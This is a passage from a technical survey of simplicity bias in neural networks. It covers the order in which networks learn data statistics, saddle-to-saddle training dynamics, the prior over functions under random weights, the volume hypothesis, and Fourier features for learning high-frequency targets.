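A linear classifier is a simple rule, but the statistics of the data can also be simple or complex. The mean of each pixel is a first-order statistic, the covariance of two pixels is second-order, and statistics that involve three or more pixels jointly are higher-order. The distributional simplicity bias hypothesis is that networks learn to use these statistics in that order. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* by training networks on ordinary images and evaluating them on altered ones throughout training.

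Their first test grafts the statistics of one class onto another. If a network uses only means and covariances, then airplane pictures with the means and covariances of trucks should come out as trucks. The edit is

x → A(x − m₁) + m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the mean images of the two classes and the matrix A converts the covariance of the first into that of the second. Among all edits that achieve this, it changes the pictures least on average. A simpler edit adjusts each pixel separately. Applied to a Pekinese with goldfish as the target class, it leaves an obvious dog with slightly reddish fur.

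On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, assigned over 40% of the covariance-edited images to the target class after 1,024 of its 65,536 training steps. A network that ignored the edit would choose the target class well below the 10% of the time expected from guessing, because it would keep choosing the original class. The pixel-by-pixel edit had its greatest effect earlier, at about 512 steps.

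The second test removes the higher-order statistics. Belrose and colleagues generated images that match either a class's means alone or both its means and covariances, but are otherwise as random as possible. The synthetic CIFAR-10 images look nothing like airplanes or frogs to a person, but networks classified many of them correctly early in training. Accuracy peaked sooner and at a lower level on images that match only the means than on those that also match the covariances. It later declined on both, often to below chance.

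That decline can be reconciled with the finding that networks keep their early linear classifier, because the two experiments use different images. On real photographs, simple and complex statistics usually indicate the same class, so a network that has dropped its early rule and switched to the complex statistics still gets the easy images right. In the altered images, the two kinds of statistics no longer agree in this way.

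Language models learn the statistics of text in a similar order. Belrose and colleagues generated sequences that match real text only in how often each token (a word or part of one) occurs, and others that also match which token tends to follow which. They tested how well the Pythia language models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, predicted these sequences during training. Within the first few hundred steps, the loss on both kinds reached a low point and then rose, with the first kind reaching its low point earlier. Unlike in the image networks, the loss later fell again. The researchers attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the statistics of a sequence while processing it, and the timing in the largest model fits that explanation.

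### Amplitude before phase

Fourier analysis gives a cleaner way to separate second-order from higher-order statistics. It represents a picture as a sum of waves, each with an image frequency, an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). If the statistics are the same everywhere in the picture, as they roughly are for textures, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels. Only the phases carry higher-order information, including edges. Combining the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph gives a noisy picture of the bird.

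Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, trained a network with 30 hidden units to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first it did about equally well on both, so it was using only amplitudes. As training continued, it did worse on the swapped patches than on the ordinary ones, because it had begun to use phase. Learning amplitude before phase is separate from spectral bias, since it concerns amplitude and phase at every image frequency.

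They also proved that phase is very hard to learn on its own. In their model, two classes of inputs with N pixels have the same means and covariances and differ only in the phase of one wave. All waves are equally strong on average. A single unit that sees one new example per step fails to find the difference if trained for far fewer than N³ steps, but finds it if trained for far more than N³ log² N. The start is difficult because random weights overlap with the informative direction by only about 1/√N. The classes first differ in their fourth-order statistics, so the reduction in loss grows with the fourth power of this overlap. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the overlap is about 1/16 and its fourth power is about 1/65,000, so the gradient is very small at first.

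Yet the texture network began using phase soon after amplitude. Ricci and colleagues traced the difference to the spectrum of natural images, in which amplitude falls roughly as 1/f with image frequency f. When they set every amplitude to one, so that the classes differed only in phase, learning began much later. When they instead gave the lace patches the amplitudes of cotton patches, the classes again differed only in phase, but the network learned much sooner. A deeper convolutional network showed the same pattern on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. A power-law spectrum therefore speeds up the learning of phase even when the amplitudes contain no information about the class.

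They attribute the speed-up to the weights growing first along the few directions in which the images vary most. If the informative wave is among them, training has only a handful of directions to search, and the number of steps should grow only slightly faster than N. In their abstract for the ICML conference, Ricci and colleagues describe the speed-up as proved, but in the full paper they state it as a conjecture because they did not calculate the effect of random fluctuations in training. The argument also does not cover a class difference that lies in one of the weak waves.

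### Why learning comes in stages

The simplest model that produces stages is a two-layer linear network, which computes W₂W₁x. Its output is a linear function of its input, but its training dynamics are nonlinear because the output depends on products of weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these dynamics for inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

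In that case the correlations between inputs and outputs split into modes, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with some strength s. From suitable starting weights, the modes evolve independently. Let a be the weight from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer and b the weight from there to its output pattern. The product u = ab is how much of the mode the network has learned, and training ends when u = s. With time in suitable units, gradient flow gives

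da/dt = b(s − u) and db/dt = a(s − u).

Each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight, so when both are tiny, hardly anything happens. If a = b, the two equations combine into

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small it grows as exp(2st), and it levels off as it nears s. The full solution is

u(t) = s·exp(2st) / (exp(2st) − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting value. The mode is half learned at about t = ln(s/u₀)/2s, so strong modes come first.

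Take two modes with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at one millionth. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

| Time | Strong mode (target 4) | Weak mode (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.49 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 0.00 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The loss stays near 8.5 at first, drops to 0.5, levels off, and then drops again. If training stopped at time 4, the network would have learned all of the strong mode and 0.3% of the weak one.

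The hidden layer causes these stages. Without it, each mode would follow du/dt = s − u, and both would be half learned at t = 0.69. The stages also differ from the fixed-kernel picture, in which a slow pattern progresses fastest at the start. Here the weak mode makes almost no progress until well after the network has learned the strong one. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula roughly matched simulations that started from small random weights. They found a similar match for a network with tanh units on the same task, but expected that match to depend on the task.

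Their assumption about the inputs leaves out one influence on the order of learning. In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2022) dropped this assumption and studied very wide linear networks with starting weights of ordinary size. These networks learn fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, whatever the labels are. The same tendency appeared in nonlinear convolutional networks, mostly early in training. The order therefore depends on the network's width and starting weights as well as on the data.

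### From plateau to plateau

At time 3 in the table, the linear network is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. The point where all weights are zero is also a saddle point. Training from small weights can move from one saddle point to the next, and the loss plateaus near each one and drops in between. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

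Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why earlier plateaus correspond to simpler functions. They measure simplicity by the number of units the network effectively uses, where a unit may be a neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. They proved that every fixed point of training in a narrow network has a matching fixed point in a wider network that computes the same function, and that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and so stay identical. A wide network in which units have identical weights therefore behaves like a narrow one until those weights diverge. As a result, a ReLU network first learns a function with few bends and adds more later.

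In linear networks, the stages separate because the modes in the data differ in strength. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, which include a simplified form of attention, the separation comes from differences in the starting weights. A weight that grows at a rate proportional to its own square takes about 1/x₀ time units to become large, where x₀ is its starting value. A weight that starts at 0.02 therefore needs about 50 time units and one that starts at 0.01 needs about 100, even if the data favour neither. The results on resting points cover many architectures, but Zhang and colleagues worked out the training dynamics only for certain two-layer networks, partly by heuristic argument.

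Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, extended part of the theory to deep ReLU networks. They analysed the fastest way out of the first saddle, which is at zero weights. Along this path, the later layers are close to rank one, meaning that all the units in a layer respond to nearly the same pattern, and the ReLUs have almost no effect. The first few layers can be more complicated, and the paper gives a dataset for which the first layer has rank two. In layer ℓ, the dominant pattern outweighs the others by a factor that grows as ℓ^(1/4), so the factor doubles when ℓ increases 16-fold. They conjecture that later saddles follow with gradually increasing complexity, but they proved only the result about the first escape.

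Networks do not always learn in stages, even when they start from small weights. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) studied deep networks with smooth activation functions and a single output. When the target contains several nonlinear features, all of them contribute together to the first escape from a saddle, in proportions that the target and the inputs fix in advance. During this escape, the network learns an approximately linear function of the input, at a speed proportional to the linear correlation between inputs and target. This suggests one reason why networks learn a linear classifier first. The theory does not apply when that correlation is zero, as it is for parity.

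### When the complex stage never comes

A network may never reach the complex stage because training ends during a plateau. Smaller starting weights make this more likely. In the two-mode example, raising the starting value from one millionth to one thousandth reduces the times at which the modes are half learned from 1.9 and 6.9 to 1.0 and 3.5, which halves the gap between them. With large enough starting weights, the plateaus can disappear and the same architecture learns smoothly.

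In deep networks the effect can be much larger. Rawal and DeWeese found that the length of the first plateau depends on how many layers start small, and that the total number of layers affects it only through a constant factor. If r layers start at a small scale ε, the plateau's length is proportional to ln(1/ε) when r is two and to 1/ε^(r−2) when r is three or more. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau 1.5 times longer with two small layers, 10 times longer with three and 100 times longer with four. A plateau in the loss is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned all it can.

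Training can also settle permanently on a simple function that does not fit the data. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves this for a regression task with a linear true function and noisy labels. If the starting weights are small and the number of examples exceeds a threshold of order d³ log d, where d is the input dimension, the network converges to nearly the same function as ordinary linear regression. It never fits the noise, however wide it is or however long it trains.

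This happens because, early in training, the units change direction much faster than they change size. With few examples, the units can settle in many different directions, but with many examples the noise averages out and only two directions remain, almost exactly opposite each other along the true linear function. By the time the units start to grow, those that share a direction receive the same updates and act as a single unit. The network then has too few distinct bends to fit individual noisy labels.

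Boursier and Flammarion tested this with 10,000 hidden units and five inputs. Below about 3,000 examples, the network fitted the training set exactly and had a much higher test loss than linear regression. Above that number, it stopped fitting the noise and its test loss came close to the noise level, the best possible. With 500 examples, 69% of the units pointed well away from the linear solution, and with 5,000 examples 91% were closely aligned with it. The threshold appeared even though the experiment did not satisfy the theorem's restrictive assumptions about the inputs and starting weights. Similar results with a more complex true function and with Adam suggest the effect is not confined to linear targets.

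Stopping at a simple function helps here because only noise remains to be fitted. During a plateau, though, the training loss alone is not enough to tell whether the remaining error is noise or a part of the true function that the network has yet to learn.

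## Why random weights already give simple functions

Spectral bias and learning in stages both come from gradient descent. But an untrained network with random weights also tends to compute a simple function, so part of the bias must come from the architecture. Researchers disagree about how large that part is. Some think training samples from the functions that fit the data, with probability roughly proportional to how often random weights would produce each one. Others think gradient descent finds functions that generalize better than a typical function sampled this way.

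### The prior over functions

The prior over functions, written P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. It depends on the architecture and the distribution of the weights, but not on training data. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured it for functions that take seven bits and return one. Seven bits have 2^7 = 128 possible values, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each input. There are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38, and if random weights had no bias, each would have a probability of 2^−128.

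They expected a strong bias because of a result from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length K of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). The result is an upper limit on the probability of each function:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. The reasoning behind limits of this kind is short. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can work out the probability of every function and assign short codes to the likely ones, so that a function with probability P gets a code of about log₂(1/P) bits. Every likely function therefore has a short description, and a function without a short description cannot be likely.

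The argument holds only if the rule that turns weights into functions is nonlinear and short to describe, many settings of the weights give the same function, and the outputs are not mostly pseudorandom, like the digits of π. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions, though they call the last one the least understood. Even then, the formula gives only an upper limit on each function's probability. A network that gave every function the same probability, 2^−128, could satisfy it, because any of these functions can be written down in 128 bits. Only an experiment can show that simple functions are likely.

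The experiment needs a stand-in for K, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every string. Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv compression, which cuts a string into words, ending each word as soon as it stops being a copy of something earlier. If a string of n bits gives N₁ words when read forwards and N₂ when read backwards, the estimate is

K = log₂(n) × (N₁ + N₂)/2.

For example, the function that returns the last of its seven input bits has the outputs 0101…, which split into three words: 0, then 1, then a copy of the pattern that runs to the end. Its complexity is 3 × log₂(128) = 21. Constant functions have the lowest complexity, 7.

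### What untrained networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to 10 billion sets of random weights for a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, the number of possible functions. This formula has no adjustable constants, and it gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. If it holds for all the functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws are enough to check only about the first ten of those orders.

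All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Probability also fell as complexity rose under three other measures: the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and two measures based on sensitivity. The same pattern appeared in random four-layer convolutional networks given 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

A prior of this kind should help only when the true function is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the small network on part of a function's outputs, its error on the rest rose with the function's complexity. On random functions it did no better than guessing. The error still rose with complexity among functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the trend was not due only to functions whose outputs are mostly zeros or mostly ones.

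The prior can also be turned into a guarantee about test error. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights reproduce all m training labels. If training picks among the functions that fit in proportion to their prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected test error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The more likely random weights are to fit the training data, the lower the upper bound this formula gives on test error. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 MNIST images, with the ten digits merged into two classes, the bound was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. That bound implies that random weights fit all 10,000 labels with a probability of roughly e^−1,400, compared with e^−6,900 for coin tosses. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, while the actual error was 32.0%.

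### Weakening the bias

These results show that random networks are biased and that trained networks generalize, but not that the bias causes the generalization. A direct test would be to weaken the bias and check whether generalization gets worse. This is hard with ReLU networks, because their bias barely changes with the size of the random weights. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) instead used tanh units, whose bias weakens as the weights get larger.

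Their networks had 10 layers of 40 units and computed the same seven-bit functions. The researchers drew 100 million sets of weights at each of several standard deviations from 1 to 8. At a standard deviation of 1, the prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network. At larger standard deviations, a function's prior probability fell less steeply as its complexity increased.

They then trained networks at scales 1 and 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training output was correct, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. On simple targets, the scale-8 networks made many more errors than the scale-1 networks. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex ones. The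 scale-1 networks most often ended with a function simpler than the target, while the scale-8 networks usually ended with a more complex one.

In another test, the researchers trained on 100 inputs and discarded every function above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit, the error grew steadily for the learner that picks at random. The scale-1 network's error hardly changed once the limit was above the target's complexity, because the network rarely arrived at complex functions even when they were allowed.

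### Why a weaker bias is not enough

Mingard and colleagues estimate that the scale-8 network's simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Despite this bias, the network generalizes badly because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each function's probability falls as 2^−K, the two cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity at scale 1.

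Now suppose that the prior falls only as 2^(−0.8K). The table compares two levels of complexity, leaving out a constant factor in each prior.

| | Complexity 20 | Complexity 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 2^20 | 2^100 |
| Weight of each function if the prior falls as 2^−K | 2^−20 | 2^−100 |
| Total weight of the level | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of each function if the prior falls as 2^(−0.8K) | 2^−16 | 2^−80 |
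| Total weight of the level | 2^4 | 2^20 |

With the weaker prior, any single function at level 20 is still 2^64 times as likely as one at level 100. But there are 2^80 times as many functions at level 100, so a random network is 2^16, or about 65,000, times as likely to compute a function at level 100 as one at level 20.

Enough training data can make up for this. If the target has complexity 20 and there are 30 training examples, a complex function unrelated to the target matches each label half the time, so a fraction 2^−30 of the functions at complexity level 100 fits all the data. Under the steeper prior, these functions have a total weight of 2^−30 and the target has 2^−20, so the target is about 1,000 times as likely as all of them together. Under the weaker prior, they have a total weight of 2^−10 and the target has 2^−16, so together they are 64 times as likely as the target. The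 target becomes as likely as all of them together at 20 examples under the steeper prior and at 36 under the weaker one.

One objection to the tanh experiment is that the scale of the random weights is also the scale at which training starts, and the starting scale affects training in ways that have nothing to do with the prior. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the outcome of training without training anything. If training samples from the prior, the probability of ending at complexity K after m examples should be proportional to

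P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m,

where P(K) is the prior probability of that level of complexity and ε(K) is the error of the best functions there. The second factor is the chance that such a function fits the training data. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples about 0.1% of the time. The predictions captured the main trends in the trained networks at both scales, for three targets and several sizes of training set. This is good evidence that the prior, rather than some side effect of large starting weights, causes most of the difference, at least in these very small problems.

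The evidence for images is less direct, because the networks are too large for the calculation that worked on seven bits. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and test error rose with weight scale and depth. On MNIST, larger random weights also gave more complex functions before training. Also on MNIST, the networks with the stronger bias lost part of their advantage when the researchers corrupted 25% or 50% of the labels. These results all fit the explanation.

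### Which components produce the bias

The tanh result shows that not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues looked for the components responsible for this bias. They drew random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by frequency, polynomial order and compressibility.

| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
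|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar units | Width | Other units, such as tanh, Gaussian and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the added constants | Large weights |
| Layer normalization | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

ReLU networks stayed simple at every depth and weight size that Teney and colleagues tried. Larger weights don't make these networks more complex because doubling the input of a ReLU unit only doubles its output, so scaling up all the weights and constants stretches the function vertically without adding oscillation. A tanh unit, however, levels off at −1 and 1, so larger weights turn its gentle slope into something close to a sudden step, and further layers can combine these steps into a very irregular function.

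Layer normalization rescales signals to a standard size before each activation function, which removes the effect of weight size on complexity for every activation function. Residual connections let signals bypass the nonlinear steps that would otherwise accumulate with depth. This reduces complexity to some of the lowest levels measured, whatever the activation function. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, raises complexity even in ReLU networks.

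To show that the bias is avoidable, Teney and colleagues built a network that adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies and learns only their amplitudes and phases. With random weights, all frequencies are equally strong and the output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but they found it practically useless because it has no preference for any level of complexity.

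Complexity before training also predicted what networks learned. In one test, the inputs were lists of whole numbers and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three versions but generalized only when the divisor was 10. Multiplying the input to each unit by a suitable constant let some networks with other activation functions solve all three, and faster alternation needed a larger constant.

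In a second test, the label could be read either from a handwritten digit or from a coloured band beside it. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate constant, so weakening the bias towards simplicity helped only until the bias suited the task. Matching complexity is also not sufficient, because some activation functions failed the remainder test at every setting.

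The same components matter in transformers, the architecture behind language models. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each with new random weights. The sequences were fairly compressible on average. Switching to ReLU units made them more compressible, while switching to tanh or sine units made them less compressible.

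A trained network's simplicity does not come from starting at a simple function. Teney and colleagues began gradient descent at weights that compute a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simplicity, and training did not end at a complex function. They conclude that the architecture shapes both the untrained network and the solutions that training finds, but they note that their experiments do not rule out a separate contribution from gradient descent.

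### Does training just sample from the prior?

The strongest case that it does comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They compared two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. The first is the probability that random weights give f, among all random weights that fit S:

P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S).

The second, P_SGD(f|S), is the probability that a network trained by stochastic gradient descent from a random start ends at f. If the two probabilities are equal, training adds no bias toward particular functions beyond the prior's, and only finds a function that fits the data faster than sampling random weights would.

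To estimate how likely training is to produce each pattern of answers on a fixed test set, they trained between 10,000 and a million copies of each network, stopped each copy at the first epoch with no training errors, and counted how often each pattern appeared. They could not estimate the same probabilities for random weights that fit the training data by drawing weights at random, because almost none would fit. Instead, they relied on the outputs of an infinitely wide random network following a joint normal distribution, called a Gaussian process, from which the probabilities can be calculated or approximated.

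The two probabilities correlated closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on data that included MNIST, clothing images and film reviews. The result also held for several variants of gradient descent. The agreement is striking because P_B can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the data. The researchers treat the remaining differences, which depended on details such as the optimizer and batch size, as second-order effects.

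The calculation of P_B assumes infinite width and, for the standard classification loss, relies on a further approximation. The researchers also compared the two probabilities only for functions that training had found. In the earlier work by Valle Pérez and colleagues, trained networks had weights with a variance about ten times smaller than the random weights used in their calculations, and using the smaller variance in the formula for test error gave guarantees worse than 50%. They suggest that gradient descent may reach better solutions than random sampling would.

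Infinitely wide networks described by a Gaussian process do not learn new internal features during training. Mingard and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that gradient descent probably makes such learning possible, and that feature learning probably helps explain why deep networks beat other methods on large datasets. They claim that the prior explains why large networks generalize at all, not why one network does better than another.

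### The volume hypothesis

A more direct test is to measure how well a finite network generalizes when its weights are random but happen to fit the training data. According to the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, weights that fit the data and generalize well take up far more of weight space than weights that fit it and generalize badly. Gradient descent would then find weights that generalize well simply because most weights that fit the data do.

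Two later tests gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeatedly drew random weights until a set fitted the training data, and these networks generalized worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from molecular simulation and found that typical solutions often generalized as well as trained networks or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the first test had used at most 32 training examples and the second many more, and they tested amounts in between.

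The study used networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, so volume can be measured by counting weight settings. The smallest network has 75,958 weights and 2^75,958 possible settings. To estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, the study used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time.

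1. Propose a flip and find the training and test accuracy of the new setting.
2. Accept the flip for certain if the new combination has a lower estimated count than the current one, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the two estimates.
3. Raise the estimate for wherever the walk now stands, which discourages a return.
4. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, continue with smaller adjustments.

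When the adjustments become negligible, the estimates give the relative number of settings for each combination. The longest runs took more than 600 hours. For the smallest of three architectures, the table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training data with the accuracy of trained networks. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of clothing images in ten classes.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent on all examples at once | Stochastic gradient descent |
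|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Networks with random weights that fit the training data do much better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, so the prior accounts for some of their performance. Trained networks do better still, but for all three architectures on both datasets, their lead was smaller with 300 examples than with 30. Pakman and colleagues conclude that training matters most when data are scarce and that architecture matters more as the data grow, which would explain why the two earlier tests disagreed.

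The trend is less clear beyond 300 examples. In 4 of the 12 comparisons, the lead grew between 300 and 600 examples, and at 600 it was still between 5 and 14 percentage points. A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. In the MNIST comparisons, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as those trained by full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results refute the strong claim that training only samples from the solutions, at least for these networks, but they do not establish that gradient descent's advantage disappears with enough data.

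Gradient descent on all the examples at once matched or beat the stochastic version in 16 of 18 comparisons, so the randomness of small batches does not explain whatever training adds here. The networks are small, and weights restricted to two values are unusual in practice.

Architecture also affects whether randomly sampled weights that fit the data generalize. Teney and colleagues report that such weights still generalize after a change of loss function, but not when their sine-wave network replaces the ordinary one. Pakman and colleagues accordingly regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. The prior can be stated without reference to the true function, but whether most solutions generalize depends on that function.

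### Small weights and short programs

One thing that training can add is a pressure towards small weights. Most modern training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that for one class of networks, the smallest weights that can compute a function are tied to the length of the shortest program for it:

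min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

Here θ is the list of all weights, ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of their absolute values raised to a power p of at least 1, and δ is the smallest nonzero size a weight can have. The minimum is over all networks that compute f, of any size. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit. If every nonzero weight has size δ, the left side is just the number of nonzero weights. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need about 50,000 nonzero weights.

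The proof first shows that a small network gives a short program, because a network with n nonzero weights can be written as a program that lists their positions, using about log₂ n bits for each. To convert a program into a network, Musat then stores the program in the positions of the nonzero weights in a large matrix of mostly zeros, where each nonzero weight again encodes about log₂ n bits. A small additional circuit reads the program and runs it.

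The theorem requires a network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly and has unlimited working memory, so that it can run any program. The weights must also have fixed precision. Musat proves the theorem for a transformer of this kind and expects it to hold for similar looped networks. It doesn't cover most of the networks discussed so far, because they have a fixed number of layers.

Under these conditions, and with the right strength of weight decay, the best possible solution to the training problem compresses the data almost as well as any program could. But Musat does not show that gradient descent reaches this solution. The result also does not extend easily to random weights. When Musat drew all weights independently from one distribution and let the network grow without limit, either networks with small weights became vanishingly rare or almost every network produced no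 output, depending on the distribution. It remains open whether distributions of the first kind could still favour short programs in some other way.

The theorem also concerns a different kind of simplicity from the low frequencies that spectral bias favors. Parity is a high-frequency function, but one of these looped networks can compute it for strings of any length with a fixed set of small weights.

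## When the true function is complex

A network biased towards simple functions underfits a complex target, even when no shortcut is available. Examples of such targets include images with sharp edges, rapidly oscillating solutions to equations, and the parity of a bit string, which changes whenever one bit flips. Researchers can weaken the bias in these cases, but if they weaken it too much, the network fits the training points and predicts poorly between them.

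### Why coordinate networks blur pictures

A coordinate network represents a single picture by mapping each pixel's position to its colour, so fine detail in the picture is a high-frequency part of the target function. The kernel eigenvalues of a plain ReLU network fall so fast with frequency that training barely fits this detail, and the picture comes out blurred. Networks that represent three-dimensional scenes or medical scans in this way have the same problem.

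Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, solved it by changing the input. They replaced the position v with a list of waves of fixed frequencies b₁ to bₘ, called Fourier features:

γ(v) = (cos 2πb₁v, sin 2πb₁v, …, cos 2πbₘv, sin 2πbₘv).

The dot product of the lists for two positions is Σ cos 2πbⱼ(v₁ − v₂), which depends only on their separation. The network's kernel is a function of this sum, so the frequencies determine how quickly the kernel falls with distance.

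A single frequency b maps each position v to a point on a circle at angle 2πbv. With b = 1, two positions 0.01 apart are 3.6 degrees apart on the circle. The circle kernel that Basri and colleagues derived is then 0.5 between each position and itself and 0.4895 between the two, so the network learns the difference between their outputs about 94 times more slowly than their average. With b = 25, the positions are 90 degrees apart, the kernel between them falls to 0.125, and the ratio is only 1.7. But this frequency also maps positions 0.04 apart to the same point, so the network must give them the same output. The remedy is to use many frequencies at once.

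For images, Tancik and colleagues drew 256 frequencies from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They trained each network on a regular grid containing a quarter of the pixels and tested it on the rest. Scores are in decibels, and an increase of 10 decibels means one tenth the squared error.

| Input to the network | Photographs | Images of text |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 19.32 | 18.40 |
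| One wave per coordinate | 21.71 | 20.48 |
| Several frequencies along each axis | 24.95 | 27.57 |
| Random frequencies in all directions | 25.57 | 30.47 |

Random Fourier features reduced the squared error roughly fourfold on photographs and 16-fold on text, which consists mostly of sharp edges.

The scale σ has to suit the picture. If it is too low, the picture stays blurred. If it is too high, the kernel is so narrow that training on one pixel hardly affects its neighbours, and the network matches the training pixels but produces noise between them. Tancik and colleagues showed this on 32 points from a one-dimensional signal. Stronger high-frequency features always lowered the training loss, but the test loss was lowest when the features' amplitudes fell as 1/f, as the signal's own did. In another test, they drew the frequencies from four families of distributions and found that only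 the standard deviation mattered, not the shape of the distribution.

Training does not find the right scale by itself. In an experiment where Adam adjusted the frequencies along with the weights, the frequencies barely moved and the results did not improve. The scale therefore has to come from tests on held-out data or from prior knowledge of the target.

### Differential equations with fast solutions

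A physics-informed network represents the unknown solution of a differential equation. Its loss measures how badly the output violates the equation at sampled points and the boundary conditions, so training needs no examples of the solution. Classical iterative solvers remove rapidly oscillating errors within a few steps but take much longer to remove smooth ones, while networks do the opposite. Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, note that multigrid methods, which alternate between coarse and fine grids, reduce errors at all frequencies equally fast, and that networks have yet to match this.

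One of their examples is the equation u″ + 205²u = sin 3x, with u = 0 at x = −1 and x = 1. Its exact solution adds a slow wave, sin 3x, to a fast wave, sin 205x, which is about a fifth as strong. An ordinary network failed to capture the fast oscillation. A network of the form

Σ Aₘ(x) cos ωₘx + Bₘ(x) sin ωₘx

captured it, because the small networks Aₘ and Bₘ only have to learn how the strength of each wave varies. The comparison flatters this design, since the researchers set the frequencies ωₘ to 0, 3 and 205, which they read off the equation. The number of frequencies needed also grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

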